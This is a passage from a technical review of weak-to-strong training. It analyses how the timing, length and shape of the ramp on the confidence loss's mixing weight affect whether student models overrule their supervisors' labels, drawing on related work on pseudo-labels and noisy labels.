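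These experiments had no supervisor, which is equivalent to a mixing weight of 1. They show how strongly a model's own answers can sustain themselves without competing labels, but not how often this happens at a weight of 0.5 or 0.75, where every target includes a weak label.

Self-training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the cycle five times. Overall accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, which hides most of the harm. The model became more confident, and its accuracy on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

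Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to two details of the procedure. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling method discarded unlikely words, so it often picked the most likely one. In a single run with both details removed, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat, because training on exact samples from a model's own distribution gives an average gradient of zero.

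The same reasoning applies to the confidence loss. If the model's own label were sampled as 1 with probability f, it would contribute no gradient on average, just like an unrounded label. This would prevent lock-in, but it would also prevent any lasting correction.

### Does lower entropy favour early confidence?

A theoretical result seems to argue for high confidence from the first step. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* derives an upper bound on the student's error that falls as its predictions become less uncertain. If y is the correct answer, f the student's prediction and p the supervisor's, the bound is

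E[CE(f, y)] ≤ E[CE(p, y)] − E[CE(p, f)] + E[H(f)] + ε

E is the average over inputs and training randomness. CE(p, f) is the reverse cross-entropy that Yao and colleagues used. H(f) is the entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at complete confidence. The paper concludes that confident predictions help a student outperform its supervisor and notes that the confidence loss encourages them.

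The difference CE(p, f) − H(f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Apart from ε, the bound is therefore the supervisor's error minus the student's distance from the supervisor. A given disagreement lowers the bound by the same amount whether the student or the supervisor is right.

The correction comes through the residual term ε, the product of two root-mean-square distances. The first is between the student's prediction and the correct answer. The second, measured in log-probabilities, is between the student and the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student. Both distances are large when the student is confidently wrong and contradicts its supervisor.

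The simplest case has one example and one fixed supervisor, with a weak label of 0.20. The table shows the bound for a student at 0.80 and at 0.99, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Student's prediction | Correct answer | Entropy | Bound without residual | Residual | Student's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
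| 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.61 | 2.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.06 | −1.32 | 6.53 | 4.61 |

When the correct answer is 1, more confidence lowers the residual and the actual loss. When it is 0, more confidence still lowers the entropy and the part of the bound without the residual, but the actual loss nearly triples. The inequality holds because the residual rises from 2.22 to 6.53. Without the residual, the bound would be negative, and a cross-entropy loss can't be negative.

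The residual is zero when the student's predictions match a suitable average of the supervisors that could have produced it. A student that trains on its own hard labels while contradicting the supervisor moves away from that average, so these disagreements fall outside the conditions under which lower entropy clearly helps. The bound also describes a finished student and has no term for when the student became confident. According to the paper, the warm-up for the confidence loss needs careful tuning in practice.

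## When to start and how long to ramp

The start and length of the ramp have to be a compromise, because the student's own labels are poor early in training and begin to repeat the supervisor's errors later. Between these two stages, the student's accuracy can peak and then fall, even as its agreement with the supervisor keeps rising.

### Why accuracy can peak before training ends

Training on weak labels raises both r, the student's agreement with the supervisor's correct answers, and w, its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor's accuracy is a, the student's accuracy rises only while a times the increase in r exceeds (1 − a) times the increase in w. With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the student's accuracy peaks when w starts to rise more than 2.3 times as fast as r. The invented figures below illustrate one such student.

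| Training completed | Agreement with correct answers (r) | Agreement with mistakes (w) | Student accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 45% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| 15% | 93% | 52% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 97% | 70% | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| 100% | 98% | 80% | 74.6% | 92.6% |

The student learns most of the correct labels quickly and the wrong ones more slowly. Someone without ground-truth labels would see only the last column, train to the end and lose about 5 points of accuracy.

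Burns and colleagues found this pattern when students trained for a single pass on the preference data behind ChatGPT. If the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. With larger gaps, it often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the pass. It fell because the student was learning how the supervisor tends to answer. Memorising individual examples can't explain the fall, because the student had seen each example at most once.

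To measure how much PGR was lost by not stopping at the best point, they used correct labels to find that point in each run. Stopping there added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the preference data. On the language tasks, it added about 15 points over the end of training and about 10 over the point that agreed best with held-out weak labels, so stopping by weak labels recovered only about a third of that 15-point difference. For large gaps, stopping by correct labels beat stopping by weak labels by 15 points, and the confidence loss cut this advantage to about 5. All these figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

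Longer training can make the problem worse. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had small language models supervise larger ones from the same families, without the confidence loss. With more passes over the data, the students' accuracy fell towards their supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of the smallest, which had supervised it.

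The paper also derives a limit on how much a student can gain:

student error ≥ supervisor error − C · √D

Here C is a constant and D measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises D, so a student that drives D to zero loses its advantage. This does not explain why the GPT-2 student ended up worse than its supervisor, since a perfect copy would have matched it. The student may also have memorised individual labels during repeated passes over only 4,000 examples, so the experiment probably combines two kinds of overfitting.

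An alternative to changing the schedule is to improve the training data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?* (Shi, 2025) improves both the labels and the questions in two stages, because simply discarding wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. On two mathematics benchmarks, the method raised PGR significantly, to as much as 100% for some models.

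### The ramp as soft early stopping

Once the mixing weight passes an example's flip point, the student's disagreement with the supervisor can sustain itself. The ramp may therefore act as a soft form of early stopping, in which training continues but the weak labels have much less effect on the student's answers. If that is right, the best time to cross the flip points is near the student's peak accuracy, when it has learned most of what the supervisor gets right but few of its errors.

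This is an inference from how the loss works. Burns and colleagues describe a single ramp length, so their results can't confirm it. It would be doubtful if the best crossing time stayed the same for students whose accuracy peaks at different times, or if crossing long after the peak did no harm. It would also be wrong if students changed their answers as freely after the crossing as before it.

Even if the inference is right, preserving the peak can't explain all of the confidence loss's benefit. Freezing a student at its peak would only match perfect early stopping, which added about 15 points of PGR for large gaps. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR by about 55 points. The comparison is rough because the 15 points cover a range of model pairs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that students kept improving after the crossing.

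One plausible explanation is that the student keeps learning from weak labels it agrees with, while those it overrules no longer pull it to the opposite answer. If it overrules mostly mistakes, the training targets become more accurate than the weak labels, and the improvement can spread to other examples through the shared parameters. The crossing would then matter because it determines which weak labels the student keeps learning from, and a student with poor answers at that point would reject too many correct labels.

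### When the weight crosses the flip point

For a linear ramp, the crossing time follows directly from the schedule. If α* is an example's flip point, h the length of the hold and r now the length of the ramp, both as fractions of training, the crossing comes at

s* = h + r · α* / α_max

The table gives crossing times for three weak labels when the student's own label is 1 and there is no hold. It uses the ramp lengths and final weights from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The published recipe also uses the two 20% ramps.

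| Ramp length | Final weight | Crossing for p = 0.40 | Crossing for p = 0.20 | Crossing for p = 0.05 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 6.7% | 15% | 18.9% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 4.4% | 10% | 12.6% | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 47.4% | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 11.1% | 25% | 31.6% | 0.5625 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 33.3% | 75% | 94.7% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 22.2% | 50% | 63.2% | 0.375 |

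Under the published recipe, the student starts to overrule a weak label of 0.20 at 15% of training with a final weight of 0.5, and at 10% with a final weight of 0.75. This happens earlier with the higher final weight because the weight rises faster over the same ramp period. The largest students, which use the higher final weight, therefore start to overrule their supervisors sooner and more strongly than the others.

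These crossings come early in the first pass through the data. For the largest students, the weight passes 0.5, the highest possible flip point, at 13.3% of training, which is about 27% of the way through the first of two passes. At that point the student has not yet seen the other 73% of the examples, so its answers to them depend on its pretraining and on what it has learned from other examples. The right time to cross therefore depends mainly on how well the student has grasped the task as a whole.

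If a student's accuracy peaked halfway through the first pass, 25% of the way through training, the recipe would cross every flip point before the peak. That might still work well for a strong pretrained model that needs few examples to recognise the task. With a weaker student, the confidence loss would be more likely to start reinforcing its poor answers.

Even when the ramp starts without a hold, students keep following confident supervisors for a while. At a weak label of 0.05, even the largest students can't sustain a disagreement for the first eighth of training. Adding a hold before the ramp delays the point at which students can sustain a disagreement, and the delay is the same in every case.

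### Ramp length also changes the average weight

A longer linear ramp delays the crossings and also lowers the average weight, which is α_max · (1 − h − r/2). With a final weight of 0.5, stretching the ramp from 20% to 50% of training moves the crossing for a weak label of 0.20 from 15% to 37.5% of training and lowers the average weight from 0.45 to 0.375. Either change could explain a difference in accuracy. A 50% ramp to 0.5 and a 100% ramp to 0.75 both have an average weight of 0.375, but they differ in crossing times and final weights.

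The average weight on the student's own labels could matter even if the timing didn't, because raising it lowers the weight on the weak labels. For the largest students in the published recipe, the weak labels have an average weight of only 0.325. Over two passes, their total weight is the same as in 0.65 of a pass of ordinary fine-tuning. The lower total weight could reduce overfitting even if the student learned nothing from its own labels.

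Researchers could check this by keeping the schedule but leaving the strong model's own labels unrounded. Unrounded labels contribute no gradient, so only the reduced weight on the weak labels would remain. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which would largely undo that reduction, so researchers using them would need to lower the learning rate instead.

A test of timing must keep the average weight fixed, but if the final weight is also fixed, changing the hold and ramp can't move every crossing in the same direction. In the formula, h + r/2 is the midpoint of the ramp, so linear schedules with the same average and final weight have the same midpoint. For example, a 15% hold followed by a 20% ramp to 0.5 has the same average as a 50% ramp to 0.5 with no hold. With the hold, the crossing for a weak label of 0.20 comes earlier, at 30% instead of 37.5%, but the crossing for 0.40 comes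 later, at 21.7% instead of 16.7%.

A schedule can start earlier without raising the average weight if it lowers the weight later in the run. A weight of 0.5 from 25% of training to the end averages 0.375, as does a weight of 0.5 from 10% to 25% followed by 0.4 for the rest of the run. The second schedule's later weight of 0.4 is still above the flip point for a weak label of 0.20, but below the one for 0.05. Comparing the schedules only on examples with weak labels between 0.20 and 0.80 would therefore come closer to isolating the effect of the start time, although the other examples could still affect the result through shared parameters.

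The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the student that researchers evaluate, can complicate the comparison further. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used early stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels, so a student's training could in effect end before its schedule did. If it ended halfway, the average weight for the largest students would have been 0.60, compared with 0.675 for the full run. For a fair test, researchers would report the average up to the checkpoint they evaluate.

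Some papers leave out the settings needed for any of these calculations. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise the weight linearly from zero to a preset maximum, but they don't give the maximum or the length of the ramp. With no initial hold at zero, the average weight could be anywhere from half the maximum, if the ramp lasts the whole run, to almost the full maximum, if the ramp is very short.

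The omission matters because their results were mixed. On a set of science questions, the confidence loss raised PGR by 0.04 to 0.17 with all five supervisors. When the student had to write out details from transcribed voice commands, such as the time of a meeting, PGR fell with four of the five supervisors, although results varied widely between runs. Poor timing of the loss could have contributed to the falls, but so could the change from classifying text to generating it.

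### Start times in research on imperfect labels

The case for delaying the use of a model's own labels goes back to earlier work on image classifiers. Lee kept the weight on these pseudo-labels at zero for the first 100 passes, then raised it linearly to 3 by pass 600. For networks with unsupervised pretraining, the ramp ran from pass 200 to pass 800. Lee argued that too high a weight would disturb learning from the correct labels, while too low a weight would waste the unlabelled data. Lee also intended the slow increase to keep the network from settling into a poor solution. In an earlier draft, Lee used a final weight of only 0.4 and argued more directly for the delay, saying that the weight must be zero at first for the pseudo-labels to resemble the true labels.

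Lee's weight multiplies a separate loss on images that have no given label, so it is not a mixing weight. Because no label counteracts the network's prediction on those images, their flip point is effectively zero, and training can start to reinforce a wrong answer as soon as the hold ends. An explicit hold is therefore more important in Lee's setup than in weak-to-strong training, where the weak labels can still outweigh the network's predictions early in the ramp.

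Lee did not compare schedules. Pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled digits, which is evidence for the method as a whole but not for its timing. The later start for pretrained networks is a little surprising, since pretraining should make a network's predictions useful sooner.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) compared start times in *Self-Adaptive Training*. They randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained networks for 200 passes over the data. With ordinary training, the networks at first classified more of the mislabelled images correctly, but their accuracy on those images eventually fell to zero as they learned the wrong labels.

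Their method uses only the given labels during an initial hold, because early predictions are unreliable. After that, each pass keeps 90% of an image's current target and takes the other 10% from the network's predicted probabilities. If the network consistently predicts another class with high confidence, the target switches to that class after seven passes, when the given label's weight has fallen to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Each extra pass in the hold delays this switch by one pass. The table shows test accuracy for different hold lengths.

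| Length of hold | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 89.58% | – | – |
| 40 passes | 91.89% | 68.27% | 70.30% |
| 60 passes | 92.64% | 78.58% | 71.38% |
| 80 passes | 92.26% | 78.65% | 67.32% |
| 100 passes | 88.83% | – | – |

With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy is highest at intermediate hold lengths, which is consistent with the two pressures. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to its settings, which is fair for holds of 40 to 80 passes in this setting. The conclusion is less convincing with 80% noise, where shortening the hold from 60 to 40 passes lowers accuracy by more than 10 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, lengthening the hold from 60 to 80 passes lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

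Heavier noise did not require an earlier start. With 80% of the labels randomised, the network may have needed longer to learn anything reliable. Weak-to-strong researchers face the same difficulty, because a poor supervisor gives the student more errors to copy but may also slow its learning of the task.

The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because a longer hold also reduces the total influence of the network's predictions. On average, those predictions make up about 0.86 of the target with a hold of 20 passes, 0.66 with 60 and 0.46 with 100. The fall on both sides could therefore come from too much or too little self-training overall.

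The same experiments give a second reason to doubt that crossing only preserves the peak. With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy on the training images, measured against the correct labels, peaked at about 80%. With self-adaptive training, 94.6% of the final targets favoured the correct class, so the networks must have kept improving after they began to use their own predictions. The falling learning rate may also have helped.

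Huang and colleagues also started earlier for networks that would overfit faster. When they stopped randomly cropping and flipping the training images, overfitting became more severe, and they shortened the hold to 25 passes. In experiments with networks of different sizes, they made the hold inversely proportional to the network's width. They did not compare these settings with alternatives, but starting earlier for larger networks matches the published weak-to-strong recipe, in which the largest students cross their flip points first.

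The lengths themselves are a poor guide for weak-to-strong training. A hold of 60 passes through the data gave an untrained network time to learn what the images showed, whereas a language-model student starts with much of the knowledge it needs and sees each example only twice. Early in training, a network can also resist random labelling errors more easily than a supervisor's systematic errors, which a student may begin to learn along with the task.

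## The shape of the ramp

The start, length and final weight set a ramp's endpoints. The path between them determines whether the student becomes able to overrule uncertain weak labels before confident ones, or nearly all of them at about the same time.

### Formulas and crossing times

The mixing weight during the ramp is α_max · g(T), where T is the fraction of the ramp completed and the function g sets the ramp's shape. The simplest shape is a straight line, g(T) = T. *SoftMatch* (2023), a paper on semi-supervised learning, explains that earlier researchers used such a ramp to limit the influence of wrong pseudo-labels early in training.

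Other researchers have used curves. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) used a Gaussian curve, which rises slowly at first. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) used an exponential curve, which stays low even longer. It also used a logarithmic curve, which rises fastest at the start, for a probability threshold elsewhere in its loss.

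The table compares these shapes with a logistic curve and a step. The last three columns show how much of the ramp has passed when the weight reaches the flip point. These values are for a final weight of 0.75 and a student whose own label is 1.

| Shape | g(T) | Midpoint value | Average value | Crossing for p = 0.40 | Crossing for p = 0.20 | Crossing for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 22% | 50% | 63% |
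| Gaussian | exp(−5(1 − T)²) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 45% | 63% | 70% |
| Exponential | exp(−5(1 − T)) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(−10(T − 0.5))) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37% | 50% | 55% |
| Logarithmic | 1 − exp(−5T) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| Step halfway | 0, then 1 | jumps | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every gradual ramp passes the flip points in the same order, from the least confident weak labels to the most confident. The ramp's shape changes only when it reaches each point and how far apart the crossings are. The interval between the crossings for 0.40 and 0.05 takes up 41% of a linear ramp, 25% of a Gaussian ramp and 18% of a logistic ramp.

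The effect of the ramp's shape also depends on the final weight. At a final weight of 0.75, the Gaussian curve delays all three crossings compared with the straight line. At 0.5, it delays the crossing for 0.40 from 33% to 53% of the ramp, barely moves the one for 0.20, and brings the one for 0.05 forward from 95% to 90%. The crossing for 0.05 comes earlier because the Gaussian curve is above the straight line for roughly the last quarter of the ramp.

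The order in which examples cross matters only with soft labels, because with hard labels every curve acts as a step when the weight passes 0.5.

### Why the order could matter

A simple calculation gives a reason to let the student overrule uncertain labels first. Suppose the supervisor is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, and that the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's. If the student is right with probability b and contradicts a supervisor with confidence c, the odds that the student is right are

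b(1 − c) / [(1 − b)c]

These odds favour the student only when b is greater than c. A student with 70% accuracy should therefore overrule a supervisor that is 60% sure and defer to one that is 80% sure. As the student improves, it should overrule increasingly confident labels, and a gradual ramp produces this order.

Putting b in place of c in the formula for the flip point gives the weight that separates the two cases:

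α = 1 − 1/(2b)

This is 0.17 for a student with 60% accuracy, 0.29 at 70%, 0.375 at 80% and 0.44 at 90%. By this argument, the weight should follow the student's accuracy. If accuracy climbs quickly and then levels off, so should the weight. A Gaussian ramp has the opposite shape.

The assumptions are doubtful, though. The student learns from the supervisor's labels, so the two models' errors are unlikely to be independent. Examples that are hard for the supervisor may also be hard for the student, whose accuracy on them could be well below its average. That would be a reason to delay the crossings for uncertain labels. The formula also never gives a weight above 0.5, so it can justify the published final weight of 0.75 only if supervisors are overconfident.

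### The jump in OpenAI's released code

The warm-up in the code that Burns and colleagues released is closer to a step than to the linear ramp in their paper. By default, the mixing weight rises to 0.05 over the first 10% of training and then jumps to 0.5. Halfway through that period, the weight is 0.025, whereas a linear ramp to 0.5 would have reached 0.25. Nothing in the code shows whether this is deliberate.

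Before the jump, the student can sustain a disagreement only if the supervisor is less than 53% sure. The jump takes the weight past all the remaining flip points at once, except for fully certain labels, where a weight of 0.5 gives a tie. The paper's ramp to 0.5 spreads these crossings over the first 20% of training. The code reaches the crossing later than the paper's ramp does when the supervisor is less than two-thirds sure, and earlier when the supervisor is more confident. The crossing moves from 6.7% to 10% of training for a weak label of 0.40, and from 18.9% to 10% for a weak label of 0.05.

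The jump can reverse the direction of training on an example. Suppose a student predicts 0.55, its own label is 1, and the weak label is 0.20. Just before the jump, the target is 0.24, which pulls the prediction down strongly, but one step later the target is 0.60, which pushes it up slightly. On a linear ramp, the downward pull would fade gradually and reach zero only at a weight of about 0.44, so the weak label would have more time to change the student's answer.

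With the default settings, the student trains on about 10,000 weakly labelled examples in batches of 32, for two passes (625 steps). The jump comes after the student has seen only about 2,000 examples.

The code's schedule and the paper's ramp give the confidence loss almost the same average weight. The code lowers the learning rate during training, so early steps count for more, but the averages remain close when each step is weighted by its learning rate (0.406 for the code and 0.402 for the paper's ramp). The schedules therefore differ mainly in how the weight changes during training.

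The notes that accompany the code say it "does not use the exact same settings we used in the paper" but don't list the differences, so it's unclear from the code which schedule produced the published figures. They also say that results are qualitatively similar when the gap between models is large and researchers average over several runs. This is only weak evidence that the shape of the ramp matters little, because the code also uses different models and a different initial classification head from the paper.

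The code's version of the product loss accepts a warm-up length but never uses it. Comparing the product loss with the confidence loss under the default settings therefore also compares no schedule with a near-step warm-up.

### What a fair comparison would need

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of ramp shapes in weak-to-strong training. Such a comparison would need to keep the final and average weights fixed, since replacing a linear ramp with a Gaussian one of the same length also lowers the average. The schedules below all have a final weight of 0.5 and an average weight of 0.45. The table gives their crossing times as a share of all training.

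| Schedule | Crossing for p = 0.40 | Crossing for p = 0.20 | Crossing for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear over the first 20% | 6.7% | 15.0% | 18.9% |
| Logistic over the first 20% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| Gaussian over the first 16.5% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Step at 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The largest difference is between the linear ramp and the step for a weak label of 0.05. It is about 9% of training, or 56 steps in a run of 625. An effect this brief may be hard to distinguish from random variation between runs, although the student may be changing quickly at this stage.

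A longer ramp would make the test more sensitive. A linear ramp to 0.5 over the whole run has the same average weight as a step to 0.5 halfway through, but the crossing for a weak label of 0.05 comes at 95% of training with the ramp and at 50% with the step. If these two schedules still produced students of similar accuracy, the shape of a ramp over the first 20% of training would be unlikely to matter.

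### Laine and Aila's warning about fast ramps

The best-known warning against a fast ramp comes from Laine and Aila, who trained image classifiers on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In one version of their method, the network processes each image twice, with different random distortions, and a second loss penalises any difference between the two predictions. The weight on this loss rises along the Gaussian curve for the first 80 of 300 passes over the data.

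They found it very important for this rise to be slow enough, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution and learned no meaningful classification. A likely reason is that a network can satisfy the second loss perfectly by giving every image the same answer. The confidence loss uses a balanced threshold that removes the reward for that solution, so the danger is probably smaller in weak-to-strong training.

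Laine and Aila's warning is about the ramp's speed, and they do not report a comparison between the Gaussian curve and a straight line. For a ramp of a given length, the Gaussian curve protects early training better than a straight line because it reaches only 29% of its final value by the midpoint.

Laine and Aila also raised the learning rate along the same curve. Halfway through the ramp, the second loss has 29% of its final weight and the learning rate is at 29% of its maximum. OpenAI's released code instead starts at the maximum learning rate and then lowers it. The learning rate is still at 98% of its maximum when the mixing weight jumps to 0.5.

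In early tests with only 250 labelled images of house numbers, Laine and Aila saw training tend to explode during the ramp. Lowering the Adam optimiser's β2 from 0.999 to a value such as 0.99 seemed to help. Adam estimates the size of the gradients from a running average, and β2 sets how many past steps that average covers, roughly 1,000 at 0.999 and 100 at 0.99. If a rising weight makes the gradients grow quickly, a long average is too low and Adam takes steps that are too large. A sudden jump in the mixing weight could cause the same problem, though nobody has reported this for the confidence loss.

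### A logistic curve over the whole run

The 2021 version of *ProSelfLC* raises the weight on a network's own predictions along a logistic curve that lasts the whole of training. If s is the fraction of training completed, the time factor is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−B(s − 0.5)))

where B sets the steepness. The method multiplies this factor by a second one that depends on the network's confidence in each example.

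The time factor stays below 0.5 for the first half of training, whatever the value of B. Because the given labels in these experiments are hard, the network can't overrule any of them during that half, however confident it is, even though the weight is rising smoothly. *ProSelfLC* justifies this delay on the grounds that a network's early knowledge is less reliable and can include confident mistakes.

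Changing the steepness made little difference on images with no added label noise. With B at 8, 10 and 12, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 70.1%, 70.3% and 69.8%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. On the much larger ImageNet, it was 76.0%, 76.0% and 75.9%, compared with 75.5%. This is a weak test of shape, because these datasets contain few wrong labels to correct. All three curves also reach 0.5 at the same time, so the test doesn't measure the effect of moving that point.

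An ablation on CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels wrong, comes closer to testing the path. It compares the full method with the time factor alone and with a fixed weight. The best of the three fixed weights was 0.5, which is also the average of the time factor over the run. But the time factor ends close to 1, while a fixed weight of 0.5 never lets a soft prediction overrule a hard label. Any difference between the two could therefore come from the final weight as well as the path. *ProSelfLC* uses the curves to argue that its full method holds up during long training, but that method also depends on confidence, so this argument doesn't isolate the effect of time.

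### Training in separate stages

Training in separate stages is the most extreme step schedule. The student learns from weak labels alone in the first stage, and its own answers enter the training data only afterward.

Shi used this approach for mathematics problems. In the first stage, a weak model answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. Its most frequent answer becomes the label, and the share of attempts that gave this answer measures the model's confidence. Shi sets aside the questions with low confidence and trains the strong model on the rest. In the second stage, the trained strong model answers the questions that were set aside, and Shi keeps only the answers it gives consistently. Shi adds these to the filtered weak answers to form a larger training set.

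The final student starts from the original strong model, not from the first-stage student. Its labels don't change as it learns, so its early mistakes can't reinforce themselves. But any mistakes in the first student's answers remain in the training data throughout.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, with PGR in brackets. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the copy trained on correct answers. Shi gives conflicting accuracies for Llama 3 on MATH, and the table uses the ones that match the reported PGR.

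| Models and test | All weak answers | Filtered weak answers | With the student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% (36%) | 34.4% (113%) | 35.2% (121%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Filtering the weak answers produced 80% to 90% of each improvement. Adding the student's own answers then raised accuracy by another 0.6 to 1.8 points. The MATH test has only 500 questions, so the gains there amount to three or four more correct answers. On a larger test of 5,000 questions, a DeepSeek student improved from 20.0% to 21.3%, which is better evidence of a real gain. A third round, in which the improved student answered the questions still left out, added at most 0.8 points.

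The student's own answers helped only when filtered for consistency. Shi tested four confidence thresholds for the first stage, using Llama 3 on GSM8K. Adding only the student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding all its answers left accuracy unchanged at one threshold and lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2 points at the other three. A full stage of training on weak answers therefore did not make the student's answers to the discarded questions reliable.

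The AI agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on weak-to-strong training also found methods with separate stages. One trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident. It then continues from the same checkpoint for three passes over all the examples, at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68 on chat preferences without using the student's own labels. Like a gradual ramp, this method gives confident weak labels the most influence early in training, but by choosing the examples instead of changing the targets.

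A second method alternates between training and relabelling. It combines the weak labels with the strong model's initial judgments, trains a student on the result, uses the student's predictions to revise the labels, and repeats the cycle once. It reached a PGR of 0.78, but it gave no gain beyond noise on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect it failed there because the production model's initial judgments were too weak to correct many labels.

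## Letting confidence set the weight instead of a clock

A ramp applies the same mixing weight to every example at a given step, even those on which the student is only guessing. Some researchers instead set the weight for each example according to how confident a model is about it. If confident answers are usually right, the student can rely on those early and follow the supervisor for longer on the rest.

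### FixMatch and its built-in delay

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known version of this idea from image classification. It trains a network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, the network predicts the class of a lightly altered copy, such as one shifted by a few pixels. If its confidence reaches a cut-off, usually 0.95, the predicted class becomes the target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss at that step.

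Earlier methods typically raised the weight on unlabelled images during training. Sohn and colleagues kept it constant and found a ramp unnecessary. They suggest that the confidence cut-off of 0.95 may have the same effect as a ramp, because few predictions reach it early in training and more do later. By the end of training on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, 98% of predictions reached the cut-off, and 3.5% of those were wrong.

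The confidence loss has no such delay. From the first step, its balanced threshold turns the student's prediction on every example into a label, however unsure the student is, so only a low mixing weight can limit the effect of those labels. By contrast, a confidence cut-off of 0.90 would label only example A in the batch of six shown earlier.

### Weights calculated from the student's predictions

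Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed mixing weight with one that varies by example. They wanted the student to rely more on its own answer when it was confident. If z is the student's own label and v is the supervisor's prediction rounded to a hard label, their weight is

β = exp(CE(f, z)) / [exp(CE(f, z)) + exp(CE(f, v))]

The cross-entropy to a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that label, so the formula simplifies to

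β = q_v / (q_z + q_v)

where q_z is the student's probability for its own answer and q_v is its probability for the supervisor's answer.

When the two models agree, β is 0.5. When they disagree on a yes/no question, β is 1 − q_z, so a more confident student gets less weight, which is the opposite of what the paper's text describes. Putting the supervisor's term in the numerator would give the intended behaviour. The table compares the two versions when the weak label is 0.20 and the student's own label is 1.

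| Student's prediction | Weight as printed | Target | Weight if reversed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (uncertain) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 (confident) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Guo and colleagues report that the share of examples with a weight of 0.5 grew during training, which fits either version.

Neither version delays the student's own labels. Suppose each update treats the weight as a constant, as it does the student's own label. With the printed formula, as the confident student's prediction falls, the weight on its own label rises. The prediction settles at 1/(2 − p), where p is the weak label. This is 0.56 for a weak label of 0.20 and never more than two-thirds. The student still disagrees with the weak label, but so narrowly that updates on related examples could easily reverse the disagreement.

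With the reversed formula, the target is always above the student's prediction, so the student's confidence keeps growing. Even a student with 0.51 confidence gets a weight of 0.51, which is above every flip point. Any disagreement could therefore sustain itself from the first step, which makes lock-in more likely than with a ramp.

In experiments on CIFAR-100 with only the supervisor's labels, the adaptive weight beat a fixed one for all five pairs of models, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. In the pair with the widest gap between supervisor and student, the supervisor had 66.9% accuracy and the student reached 80.4% when trained on correct labels. For that pair, ordinary training on the supervisor's labels gave 73.3%, the fixed weight 74.5% and the adaptive weight 74.7%, so most of the improvement came from using the student's own labels rather than from adapting the weight. These students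 trained from scratch for 240 passes over the data, unlike the pretrained language models in most weak-to-strong experiments. With a pretrained image model on ImageNet, the adaptive weight gave 82.5% and the fixed weight 82.4%.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, used a similar formula to train models that judge video quality. Their confidence term has no own labels. It directly penalises the entropy of the student's predictions, and its weight is

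λ = min(1, s/0.1) · exp(H/T) / [exp(H/T) + exp(C/T)]

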